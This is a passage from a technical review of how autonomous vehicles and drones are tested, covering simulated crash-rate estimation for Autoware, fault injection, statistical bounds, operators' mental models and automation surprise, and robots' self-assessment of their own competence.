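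However, the method estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver, because the testers treat the vehicle under test as a black box. If the software fails in a situation that any human would handle easily, the simulator doesn't make that situation more common, so the failure appears only about as often as it would in natural traffic. When it does appear, its weight is close to 1, so in the example above it would count for as much as about 10,000 of the cut-in crashes, and the estimate would jump. The method is therefore most efficient at finding the failures that software shares with people.

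### What 3,500 simulated laps exposed

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and reported the results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). The results largely repeat those of earlier tests, because *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same crash rate.

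The assessment had two parts. The first resembled a driving test, with 14 skills such as following another car or turning left across traffic. The team generated 33 to 99 cases for each skill and ran each case three times. A single collision meant failure. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit one in 79% of the cases where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere.

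The team deliberately tested these ordinary situations, citing a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That is a good reason to test basic skills, but it doesn't show that unusual events are harmless. If 2% of driving took place in unusual conditions, and crashes were five times as likely per mile in them, those conditions would still account for only about 9% of crashes.

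In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test facility, which has traffic lights and three roundabouts. It crashed at an estimated rate of 3.01 times per thousand miles, or once every 332 miles. Human drivers crash once every 333,000 miles, about a thousand times as far, according to Michigan's crash records. The team says that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result is weak evidence about the robotaxis now on the road.

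The team had also bypassed Autoware's perception and given it the true position of everything around the car. The crashes therefore came from Autoware's decisions, and a car that relied on its own cameras might do worse.

At one crash every 332 miles, this software would have crashed often enough to be tested in natural traffic too. Ten crashes would take about 3,300 miles, which is a short distance for a simulator. A vehicle as safe as a human driver would need 3.3 million miles to produce ten crashes, so the technique is much more useful for testing safe vehicles than for testing the one in this study.

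The laps also exposed particular failures. In one, another car edged into a small roundabout as Autoware was driving round it. Autoware planned a new path to keep its distance, hit an unknown error and got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The team reported the problem to the developers, who fixed it.

In another failure, Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout and didn't respond to cars pushing in until they were in its path, which led to several collisions. Human drivers learn to watch for cars that aren't going to stop, so a competent and careful driver would probably have avoided some of these collisions.

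The first failure is a problem for the driving test in the first part of the assessment. Nobody can test every combination of speed and distance, so the team assumes that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and uses that assumption to calculate how confident it can be in a pass. A fault that appears only in one narrow arrangement of two cars breaks the assumption, because the vehicle could pass every similar case and still have the fault.

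The third problem was that Autoware stopped at a green light for a car facing a red one, because its software didn't take traffic lights into account when predicting the other car's movement. The testers found this without knowing anything about the code, but Autoware's manual already listed it as a limitation.

### Breaking the vehicle on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault and measuring what happens. Testers choose what to break, when, how badly and for how long, then compare the result with a run in which everything works.

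A test can cover some unlisted events because many causes have the same effect. If a boat keeps its course when a thruster delivers only 60% of its normal push, it can probably do so whether the cause is fishing line, a chipped propeller or something nobody has thought of. Testers who create the effect directly don't need to list its causes. This works only for events that change what the vehicle itself can do, so weakening a drone's thrusters won't show how it responds to a swinging crane.

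Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, tested LINC software in this way on the water in late 2025. A 1.5-metre uncrewed boat had to hold its position beside a 5-metre one, as ships do when they transfer supplies at sea. The team introduced hazards, including wind, a thruster failure and a simulation of the suction between two hulls moving side by side.

| Who controlled the boat | Time in the safe zone |
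|---|---|
| A person | 63% |
| A person with help from the software | 82% |
| The software, with speed and position set by a person | 94% |

After a hazard, the boat returned to safe operation 61% faster on average under the software's control than under manual control. A recovery that took a person 20 seconds would take the software about 8.

This result from the developer's own demonstration is promising, but it compares the learning software with a person steering by hand, so it doesn't show whether the software is any better than a good conventional autopilot. The figures also combine all the hazards, so the boat could have handled wind very well and the failed thruster badly. The time spent outside the safe zone doesn't show how far outside it the boat went, and beside a large ship one long excursion matters more than ten short ones.

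How testers introduce a fault can also decide the result. Suppose a drone ignores any satellite position more than 5 metres from its own estimate. Testers shift the satellite position by 20 metres all at once, and the drone ignores it and lands safely. They then repeat the test with the same total shift, but add it gradually, at half a metre per second for 40 seconds. Each new position is close to the drone's estimate, so the software accepts it and moves the estimate a little further off. The drone ends up 20 metres off course.

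A test's result also depends on where in the software the fault is introduced. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, one picture went missing and every later one carried the wrong time. A test for a missing picture would not have revealed this problem if engineers had deleted the picture after the software attached the times. The later pictures would have kept the right times, and the helicopter would probably have flown on smoothly.

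The number of fault combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. A vehicle with 30 possible single faults has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, even before testers vary the timing or the weather. They can run many of these combinations in a simulator, but they have to choose which ones to run on a real boat.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a vehicle passes every test. If p is its chance of failing each one, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

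(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is slightly too high for small n and very close for large n.

| Tests passed without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3 / n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the Michigan assessment, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases on a real track, where it faced a dummy car and a dummy child. Even if those cases had been drawn at random from the situations it would meet on the road, its true failure rate in such situations could still have been as high as 26%. That bound doesn't strictly apply, because the cases weren't random: the team made sure they included every level of risk. Liu and colleagues present the runs only as a demonstration that the method works on a track.

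Repeating a test doesn't necessarily increase the sample size. If the software always responds in the same way to the same fault, 300 runs with that fault count as one. For a claim about new kinds of events, the sample size is the number of kinds tested. Gamage and colleagues provide 350 versions of each task, but only eight kinds of change. An agent that coped with all eight could still fail on as many as 31% of new kinds, even if the eight were a random sample of the kinds it might meet.

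Driving on real roads avoids that assumption, but serious events are too rare to measure quickly. The European Commission has suggested a limit of one death per ten million hours. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet meets this limit, a company would need 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would take 1,000 days to reach that total. One death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. The company would also update its software many times in those three years, and someone would have to decide how many of the old hours still counted for the new version.

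### What a simulator leaves out

Testing in altered traffic takes fewer miles, but its estimates are unbiased only with respect to the traffic someone has modelled. In the Michigan simulator, dangerous situations arise because each simulated driver has a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. This produces a wide variety of dangerous situations, from cut-ins to drivers running red lights. The method is good at finding new combinations of behaviours already in the simulator, such as the two cars in the small roundabout, but it can't produce other kinds of events, such as a ladder falling off a truck or a person ending up underneath a car, unless a programmer adds them.

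The simulated traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because the team adjusted the simulated drivers' error rates until the crashes resembled the records.

Testers can make a simulator less predictable by breaking the connections that software has learned to rely on. *MAGIC-VFM* trained a controller to judge from camera images how much the ground would slip, then tested it in simulation on patches of ground that looked alike but slipped by different amounts. But testers can only break connections they have thought of, and the most important ones may be too obvious to notice.

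Doctor and colleagues describe such a case, from other researchers' work on an underwater vehicle. In its simulator, the sensor readings changed only when something had really changed, but in the sea they varied all the time, even when nothing important was happening. Software that had worked in the simulator kept finding differences between the sensor readings and its model of the world, and could keep making new plans while the vehicle drifted off course and lost contact with its operators. The vehicle couldn't carry out even simple tasks until the developers changed the software to treat all readings within a set range as the same situation.

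## How is it measured whether a vehicle does what its operator expects?

That underwater vehicle drifted because its software had a poor model of the sea. Operators can also have a poor model of their vehicle, and then even a sensible response may surprise them. To measure how well operators understand a vehicle, researchers mostly ask them to predict what it will do and compare the predictions with what it does. They can also look for likely mismatches on paper, before anyone operates the vehicle.

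Much of the evidence comes from airliner cockpits, where people were supervising automation decades before anyone had a fleet of delivery drones.

### What surprised airline pilots

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how airline pilots used the flight management system, the computer that flies an airliner along a programmed route. They sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of them agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% that it had modes and features they didn't understand. A mode is a setting that determines how the automation responds, so the same input can have different effects in different modes.

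The pilots also described particular surprises. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control had them level off at 29,000, and they didn't enter the new altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started its descent, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots had worked out why and started down, the computer set a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which caused an alert at air traffic control. No part had failed, but the pilots hadn't realised that the descent depended on the cruise altitude they had left unchanged in the computer.

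A questionnaire collects only the surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, and pilots with surprises to report may be more likely to reply. Sarter and Woods also put 20 pilots in a simulator for a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

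The pilots' predictions were much worse. During takeoff, two labels appear in turn on a display to show what the automatic throttle is doing. Five pilots named both labels in advance, 12 named one and three named neither. The pilots also described how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step.

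A pilot could easily fly for years without discovering this gap, because airliners rarely abandon a takeoff at that speed. A good record on ordinary missions is therefore weak evidence that an operator can predict what her vehicle will do in an unusual one. Sarter and Woods found that the training they observed taught "recipes" for particular tasks, and they recommended also teaching how the system works as a whole.

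### From the cockpit to the control desk

Researchers have since applied the idea of automation surprise to other vehicles. In *What Do We Tell Drivers*, which is about automated cars, Casner (2019) recalls that cockpit automation surprised pilots both by doing things they didn't expect and by not doing things they expected.

An operator on the ground can't feel a change in the engine's vibration or see the weather through a window, as a pilot in the cockpit can. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) calls the equivalent problem at sea a loss of "ship sense". It also describes a proposal for one person to supervise six ships in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes an hour on each. A ship could then change modes and continue for 50 minutes before anyone looked at it.

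Sibley, Coyne and Morrison (2014), in *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems*, cite a report to the US Congress that found human causes in about 68% of drone mishaps. They attribute many of these mishaps to extremes of workload and to poorly designed screens that left operators confused about what the automation was doing. The figure is from 2012, when people did much more of the flying. There is even less evidence for driverless boats, and *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) reports that researchers still know little about how field users form their mental models.

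### Asking what the vehicle will do next

The most direct measure is to stop a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask the operator questions. A widely used version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which has three levels of questions. The first two cover what is there and what it means, and only the third requires the operator to predict what will happen next.

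The US Naval Research Laboratory built this method into a simulator for people supervising several drones. The simulator pauses, the map disappears, and the operator has to say where the drones and their objectives are and where they are going. The simulator can also send such questions as chat messages while the mission continues.

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, used SAGAT with six professional drone pilots who supervised simulated building inspections. Each pilot wore a headset that showed a miniature 3D model of the site and the drones moving around it, and could take over one drone while the rest carried on by themselves. The fleets had up to 15 drones, and the pilots stayed aware of the situation with about five to ten. With more, their mental load rose and they began to wait for alerts instead of following the drones.

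Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and the people who designed the display also ran the study. But the change in strategy matters for measuring expectations, because an operator who waits for alerts has probably stopped predicting what most of her drones will do. Her expectations can then match the behaviour of only the few drones she is still following.

An interface can also cause problems. In an early version of the same display, when a pilot selected a drone, the view automatically turned, zoomed in and followed it. The pilots complained that they lost track of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced this with a gentler zoom.

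Some tests of supervision don't require any predictions. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes one in which people watch a seven-second clip of coloured drones flocking across a map. One drone disappears partway through, and the viewer has to report its colour. This measures how many drones a person can keep track of, but someone could score perfectly without knowing why the drones move as they do.

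Even questions about what a drone will do next can be too easy. If it flies straight ahead 95% of the time, an operator who extends its path on the map will be right 95% of the time. To test her knowledge of the drone's logic, the questions have to come when it is about to choose between responses, or describe a choice that hasn't arisen, such as "If the link dropped now, what would it do?" Sarter and Woods used such hypothetical questions for events that they couldn't fit into the flight. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) assessed people supervising drones for the delivery company Wing. They built some unexpected events into the mission itself, including bad weather and encounters with crewed aircraft.

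### Comparing the operator's explanation with the real logic

A researcher can also ask the operator to explain the vehicle's rules in her own words, then score the explanation against the design. The explanation shows why she makes wrong predictions. For example, if she wrongly believes that a drone with a low battery always flies home, correcting that belief may fix many of her wrong answers.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) compared explanations with predictions for algorithms rather than vehicles. Participants whose mental model completely matched the algorithm's real objective predicted its behaviour correctly 97.5% of the time, but only 133 of 1,250 participants had a model that matched highly or completely. Another 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right with a model that matched the real objective little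 or not at all.

That last group would worry an operator's employer. Someone can predict well from a wrong rule as long as it gives the same answers as the right one, but it may stop doing so in a situation nobody foresaw. For example, a drone operator who thinks her aircraft avoids rain, when it actually avoids strong wind, will predict correctly in most storms but wrongly on a dry, windy day.

Explanations also have the opposite weakness, because people often know how to use something they can't describe. Having them talk while they work can reduce this problem. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five people played captains supervising autonomous ferries from the shore and voiced their thoughts. When an alarm sounded, they went to a station where they could steer the ferry. Nobody had told them to expect the cause of the alarm, a diver's flag on a buoy, so they had to work it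 out from the scene or the software's explanation. The exercise was meant to improve a prototype and was too small to produce reliable scores.

Operators with better mental models seem to get better results. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Stubbs and others in which people directed simulated exploration robots from a distance. Some people had a "robot proxy", software that helped with planning and supervised the less capable robots. Those with the proxy understood the robots' abilities more accurately and explored more efficiently than those without it. But the proxy also did some of the work, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better understanding.

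### Surprises, overrides and trust scores

Companies that already operate vehicles can measure this more cheaply by counting events in their logs. Overrides, in which the operator takes over or cancels what the vehicle is doing, are particularly easy to count because the software records them. But an override doesn't necessarily mean the vehicle surprised the operator.

The number of times an operator overrides a vehicle doesn't show how often it surprised her. Suppose a drone operator overrides her aircraft 12 times in a month. In five cases the drone had done something she didn't expect, and in four a customer had changed the address. In the other three she saw the drone heading for a windy street and stepped in early because she knew it handles gusts badly. Those three overrides are evidence that she has a good mental model of the drone, but the total doesn't separate them from the rest.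 It also leaves out any surprise she didn't notice. When Sarter and Woods made the landing guidance signal fail in a simulator, some pilots took several minutes to realise it, although they were looking straight at the display.

For a count to be useful, the company needs to record the reason for each override and how many times the vehicle could have surprised someone. One surprise in ten lost links is much worse than one in a thousand. Long quiet stretches are also hard to assess. Sibley and colleagues point out that an operator watching a drone circle for hours may have nothing to do, so the log contains no actions to score. Many laboratory experiments avoid this by giving people six or seven tasks a minute, which is unlike the real job.

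Trust is one of Pina and colleagues' collaborative measures, and questionnaires about it are just as easy to collect. The operator rates statements such as "I can rely on this system", and the researcher averages the ratings. The average doesn't measure how well the operator predicts what the vehicle will do. An operator who knows that her drone fails in rain should give it a low score on a wet day, even though she may predict its behaviour perfectly. A high score from a colleague who had never seen the drone in rain would be a warning that he may not expect it to fail.

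In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a framework for military testing, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) distinguish a mental model, which a person brings to the mission, from trust, which is an attitude during it, and reliance, which is part of how the person makes decisions. Testers can measure reliance directly by having the automation give bad advice and seeing who follows it. Chen and colleagues report an experiment in which about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid for diagnosing faults. A questionnaire beforehand might have recorded high trust, but not whether people would stop trusting the aid when it was wrong.

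### One hundred predictions

In an invented example, a drone operator predicts before each of 100 deliveries whether the drone will complete it without help.

| | Drone succeeds | Drone fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator predicts success | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Operator predicts failure | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

She is right 78 times, so her agreement with the drone is 78%. Someone who knew nothing about the drone would have been right 82 times by predicting success every time.

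Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if her predictions had no connection with the results. She predicts success 80% of the time, and the drone succeeds 82% of the time. By chance alone, prediction and result would both be "success" in 0.80 × 0.82 = 65.6% of cases, and both "failure" in 0.20 × 0.18 = 3.6%. Together these make 69.2%, so

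κ = (0.78 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The person who always predicts success gets 0, despite being right 82% of the time. The operator knows something about her drone, but not a great deal. With only 100 predictions, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.55.

Kappa gives equal weight to the operator's two kinds of mistake. In ten cases she expected the drone to succeed and it failed. If she acts on those predictions, she over-relies on the drone, sending it out or leaving it unwatched when she shouldn't. In 12 cases she expected it to fail when it would have succeeded. If she acts on those, she under-relies on it, cancelling deliveries or taking over unnecessarily. The review of autonomous ships similarly distinguishes overuse of automation from disuse, and links both to poor judgement about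 when to rely on it.

A second operator with the same drone might also be right 78 times, but over-rely on it twice and under-rely on it 20 times. If a failed delivery costs $5,000 and a needless cancellation costs $50, the first operator's mistakes cost $50,600 and the second's cost $11,000. The first operator needs to learn when the drone fails, while the second could probably rely on it a little more.

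Kappa also depends on how often the vehicle fails. If the first operator moves to an easier route, where only 2% of deliveries fail, and predicts both failures and successes as well as before, her agreement rises to 85% but her kappa falls to about 0.07. Comparing the kappas of two vehicles can therefore be misleading unless they fail about equally often, and publishing all four numbers in the table is safer.

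"Success" and "failure" are also coarse categories. If an operator predicts "failure" because she expects a drone to give up and fly home, her prediction counts as correct even if the drone lands in a river. For unforeseen events, it is better to have operators predict the action itself, such as continuing, returning or landing. This makes the table larger but uses the same formula.

### Searching for disagreements before the first flight

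A computer can check many more combinations of modes and events than an operator could be asked about. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, shows how to do this with two state machines. A state machine lists the conditions something can be in and the events that move it from one to another. One machine describes the automation and the other describes what its operator believes about it. The computer runs both through the same events, in every possible order, and reports any sequence after which the two no longer match.

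Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. An MD-88 pilot can choose how the aircraft climbs, for example at a set number of feet per minute, and can separately switch on "altitude capture", which stops the climb at a chosen height. Just before that height, the autopilot automatically changes to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and it switches altitude capture off because the new mode takes over its job. If the pilot then adjusts the rate of climb, the autopilot leaves the levelling-off mode but altitude capture stays off, so the autopilot no longer stops the climb at the chosen height.

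One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, adjusted the climb rate a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed modes. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and he remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The crew levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His explanation was wrong, since altitude capture had been on until a few seconds earlier. His surprise alerted him to a problem but didn't correct his mental model of the autopilot.

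In the state machine representing the pilot's expectations, Rushby assumed the pilot believes that altitude capture, once on, stays on until the aircraft reaches the target height or the pilot switches it off. The software took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence of events that had surprised the captain.

He then tried a repair proposed by Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, which kept capture on until the aircraft reached the height. The software found a new disagreement: if the pilot set the aircraft to hold its present height on the way up, the repaired autopilot cancelled capture, but the pilot would still believe it was on. After Rushby fixed that, the software found a third disagreement, which involved a second press of the capture button. After one more change, the two machines agreed in every state the computer could reach, of which there were only seven. Rushby says he has no idea whether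 his description matches the real autopilot, so the example demonstrates a method but doesn't certify an aircraft.

The same approach can include an operator who forgets. Rushby added a rule that randomly reversed the pilot's belief about whether capture was on, then added a light to the autopilot that showed whether it was. If the pilot checked the light before every action, she always predicted the result correctly. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method for checking whether a display gives the user enough information to predict what the machine will do. Rushby cites their example of an airliner autopilot whose pilot couldn't accurately predict the effects of some of her own actions.

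A test pilot in a simulator represents a person better than a seven-state model does, but can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Simulator tests and state-machine checks find different problems. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines state-machine checks with simulated pilots and automation so that designers can look for surprises early.

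### The lost link and the low battery

In an invented example, a drone's operator has learned only that the drone flies home when it loses its link. But the software also makes the drone land immediately, wherever it is, if the link is down and the battery is below 25%. If the link is up, a low battery only produces a warning on her screen.

Two things can happen, a lost link and a low battery, so there are four combinations to check:

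| Link | Battery | What the drone does | What the operator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Normal | Continues | Continues |
| Down | Normal | Flies home | Flies home |
| Up | Low | Continues and warns her | Continues and warns her |
| Down | Low | Lands at once | Flies home |

The search reports the last row and two ways of reaching it. Either the link fails first or the battery runs low first. An examiner who tested each event separately would see the drone behave as expected both times.

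Suppose the link fails when a drone is 7.2 kilometres from home with 40% of its battery left. The drone turns back at 12 metres per second in still air, using 2% of its charge per minute. After seven and a half minutes the battery reaches 25%, and the drone lands 1.8 kilometres short of home, where the operator is waiting for it.

Her company could change the drone so that it always flies home, to match her mental model. That would have worked on this flight, because the drone would have arrived with 20% of its charge. In a strong headwind, it might run out of charge and crash on the way. The company could instead teach her the second rule, which costs little but relies on her remembering it years later, when something goes wrong.

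A light like Rushby's wouldn't help, because no signal reaches her screen while the link is down. But the computer on her desk has the last battery reading and the planned route, so it could estimate when the drone's battery will reach 25% and mark the likely landing place on her map.

The engineers should then add more events and search again. For example, the link might come back while the drone is flying home. The operator may never have thought about whether the drone would then resume the delivery, in which case her mental model contains no prediction to compare with the drone's behavior.

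These checks cover only what the engineers write down. For the Fire Scout, both state machines would have shown a return home while the real helicopter flew towards Washington. The method also works better for software with clear modes, such as a lost-link procedure. A robotaxi that brakes because a neural network has misread a shadow hasn't changed mode. Rushby acknowledges that his approach doesn't cover operators who can't recall the right mental model in time or have too much else to attend to.

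### Does asking change the answer?

Asking a person to predict what a vehicle will do makes them think about it, which they might not have done otherwise. In Sarter and Woods's study, for example, sixteen pilots forgot to mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. When the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three of them realised that they had missed it. This leading question raised the number of correct answers from four to seven.

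Stopping a simulation repeatedly can have a similar effect, because operators learn what the questions will be. Someone who has twice had to mark every drone's position on a blank map will probably start memorising positions. Asking questions by chat message leaves the mission running but gives the operator another task. Sarter and Woods asked their questions during quiet parts of the flight without interrupting it, which seems the least disruptive choice. But the answers describe quiet moments, whereas the MD-88 captain's surprise developed within seconds during a busy climb.

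If questions during a test mainly make people more attentive, their scores are too high, and a bad score is more informative than a good one. It isn't certain that questions mainly have this effect, since an interruption can also make someone lose track of what is happening.

Researchers can measure the effect of questioning operators by not questioning some of them. In the lost-link case, they could have each operator send a van to recover the drone and record where she sends it, which shows where she expects the drone to be without anyone asking her. If 15 of 20 operators who had answered questions earlier sent the van to the right place, but only nine of 20 who hadn't did so, the questions probably improved the operators' predictions.

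### Matching expectations by failing

A vehicle can also match its operator's expectations perfectly by failing whenever she expects it to. Suppose a drone always fails in rain and never fails otherwise, and it rains on 40 of 100 days. Its operator knows this and predicts every outcome correctly, so kappa is 1. A better-built drone fails on five of the 100 days, for unknown reasons. Its operator predicts success every day, so agreement is 95% but kappa is 0.

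The first drone is the worse aircraft because it can't fly in rain, but it may be the better one to own. Its operator keeps it indoors when it rains, and it completes 60 deliveries and loses nothing. The other drone completes 95 and has five failures. The first drone is worth more to its operator if each failure costs more than seven deliveries are worth.

Expectation match is therefore valuable in its own right, but mostly because someone who expects a failure can avoid it. If a drone hovers in the path of a swinging crane, its operator's correct prediction that it would hover has no such value. A manufacturer with a target for expectation match alone could meet it by making a robotaxi that stops for everything, so the score should appear beside measures of how well the vehicle copes and whether its responses are appropriate.

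The first drone also loses its advantage if the rain starts halfway through a flight, because its operator can still predict the failure but can no longer cancel the delivery. An evaluator should therefore record when the operator made each prediction as well as whether it was right.

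## Can a vehicle tell its operator what it will fail to handle?

An operator who knows that her drone fails in rain can keep it indoors when it rains, but she may learn this only after losing several parcels. The drone's software could warn her sooner, because it has the battery reading, the planned route and the records of earlier flights. Researchers call this competence or proficiency self-assessment. It covers more than the fault detection in Steinfeld's criteria for self-awareness, since a vehicle with no faults may still be unable to do the job.

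*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes self-assessments that a robot makes before, during and after a task. Tern, the survey vehicle that spent six hours mapping the seabed in the wrong place, made none of them. Before the mission, its software could have calculated when its position error would pass the limit. During the mission, it could have warned the operator as the limit approached. Afterwards, it could have marked most of the map as unreliable. That wouldn't have recovered the lost ship time, but it might have stopped someone from using the map.

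### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose a drone's software states a 90% chance of success before each of ten deliveries, and six succeed. The usual way to score such statements is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between forecast and result:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here pᵢ is the stated chance of success on task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Each of the drone's six successes adds 0.1² = 0.01, and each of its four failures adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, which divided by the ten tasks gives a score of 0.33.

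A second drone also completes six deliveries out of ten, but its software gives a 60% chance of success each time. Each success scores 0.16 and each failure 0.36, so the average over the ten deliveries is 0.24. The second drone is no better at delivering parcels than the first, but its predictions are more accurate.

The figures still don't help the operator choose which deliveries to cancel, because they are the same every time. She needs software that gives lower figures before failures than before successes. Researchers often measure how well software does this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated figure than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

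| What the software states | Brier score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% every time | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% before the six successes, 20% before the four failures | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Both measures are useful. Software that gave a 51% chance of success before every success and 49% before every failure would also have an area of 1, but an operator who believed those numbers would think every delivery was about as likely to fail as to succeed.

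### Simulating the plan

Software can produce such a figure by rehearsing the task. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for what they call machine self-confidence, with five factors: the likely outcome, the quality of the software that chooses the plan, the accuracy of the vehicle's model of the world, the match with what the user wants, and past experience. They have worked out how to compute the first two.

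The first is called outcome assessment. The software simulates its plan many times, varying the chance events each time, and compares the results with a standard that the operator sets. In the simplest version, it reports the share of results that meet the standard.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) used a version that also weighs how good or bad the results are. Its simulated robot crosses a grid to a goal. The robot loses a point for each move, gains 100 for arriving and loses 100 for driving into a crater. The software runs the plan 100 times and compares the points gained in runs that end above zero with the points lost in runs that end below it. It then turns the comparison into a confidence label, from "very bad" to "very good".

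In an invented case, 80 of 100 runs reach the goal after 30 moves and score 70 points each. The other 20 end in a crater after 20 moves and lose 120 points each. The gains total 5,600 points and the losses 2,400. If the successful runs instead need 90 moves, they score only 10 points each. The robot still arrives in 80 runs out of 100, but the losses are now three times the gains, and the stated confidence drops. Because the robot reports its confidence "in navigating to the goal", an operator could easily mistake the label for the chance of arriving.

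Both versions have a more serious weakness when the event is missing from the simulator. If a drone's simulator contains no tower cranes, the drone may complete all 100 simulated flights and report very good confidence before a real flight in which it meets one. Running 10,000 simulations would only make the wrong answer more precise. The third factor, the accuracy of the vehicle's model, should expose this problem, but Israelsen and colleagues leave its computation to future work.

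*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) offers a partial remedy, in which the software repeats the assessment during the task when its observations differ from its model's predictions. A drone slowed by an unexpected headwind could then lower its estimate in time to turn back. But it would have no such warning of a crane until the crane was within range of its sensors. Even then, the new simulations would leave out the crane unless the software could add what the sensors had found.

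### Checking what the plan relies on

Assumption tracking doesn't require anyone to simulate the event, because it starts from what the vehicle's software needs in order to work. A route planner may assume that obstacles stay where they are, and the steering software may assume that the vehicle goes straight when its wheels turn equally. In the method described in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022), designers list these assumptions and write a small program for each, called a checker, which reports at every moment whether the assumption holds. A swinging crane jib breaks the assumption about obstacles even if nobody on the project thought about cranes.

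A mission can still succeed when an assumption is broken, so the software compares it with past missions. Gautam and colleagues' simulated robot had to reach a charger before a deadline. Its software first estimates the arrival time as if every assumption held. It then finds the 15 moments in past runs that most resemble the present one, based on the checkers' results and the robot's progress so far. For each moment, it divides the time the run actually took by the time the software would have estimated at that point, then multiplies the present estimate by the result.

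Suppose the estimate is 200 seconds, the deadline is 300, and there are only five similar moments, all equally close. Those runs took 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0 times as long as estimated. The predicted times are 220, 240, 280, 320 and 400 seconds. Three of the five meet the deadline, so the software reports a 60% chance of success.

The researchers ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes while interfering with the robot's camera and wheels. The software learned from two mazes and made predictions in the other two. With the checkers, it distinguished successful runs from failures early, while a predictor based only on progress took longer. The software had already encountered the same kinds of interference in the mazes it learned from.

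In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) tested conditions that the training runs didn't cover. In one simulation, they damaged the robot's motors so badly after 60 seconds that it moved in circles when it was supposed to go straight. The checkers detected the broken assumptions, but the software kept predicting success for a long time because the training data contained nothing so severe.

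They also tested a real robot arm that arranged coloured blocks on a table. For the first minute, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker meant to detect moving objects didn't work properly, and the predictor that relied only on checkers wrongly predicted success. The predictors that counted completed moves, with or without the checkers, predicted within about 40 seconds that the task was likely to fail.

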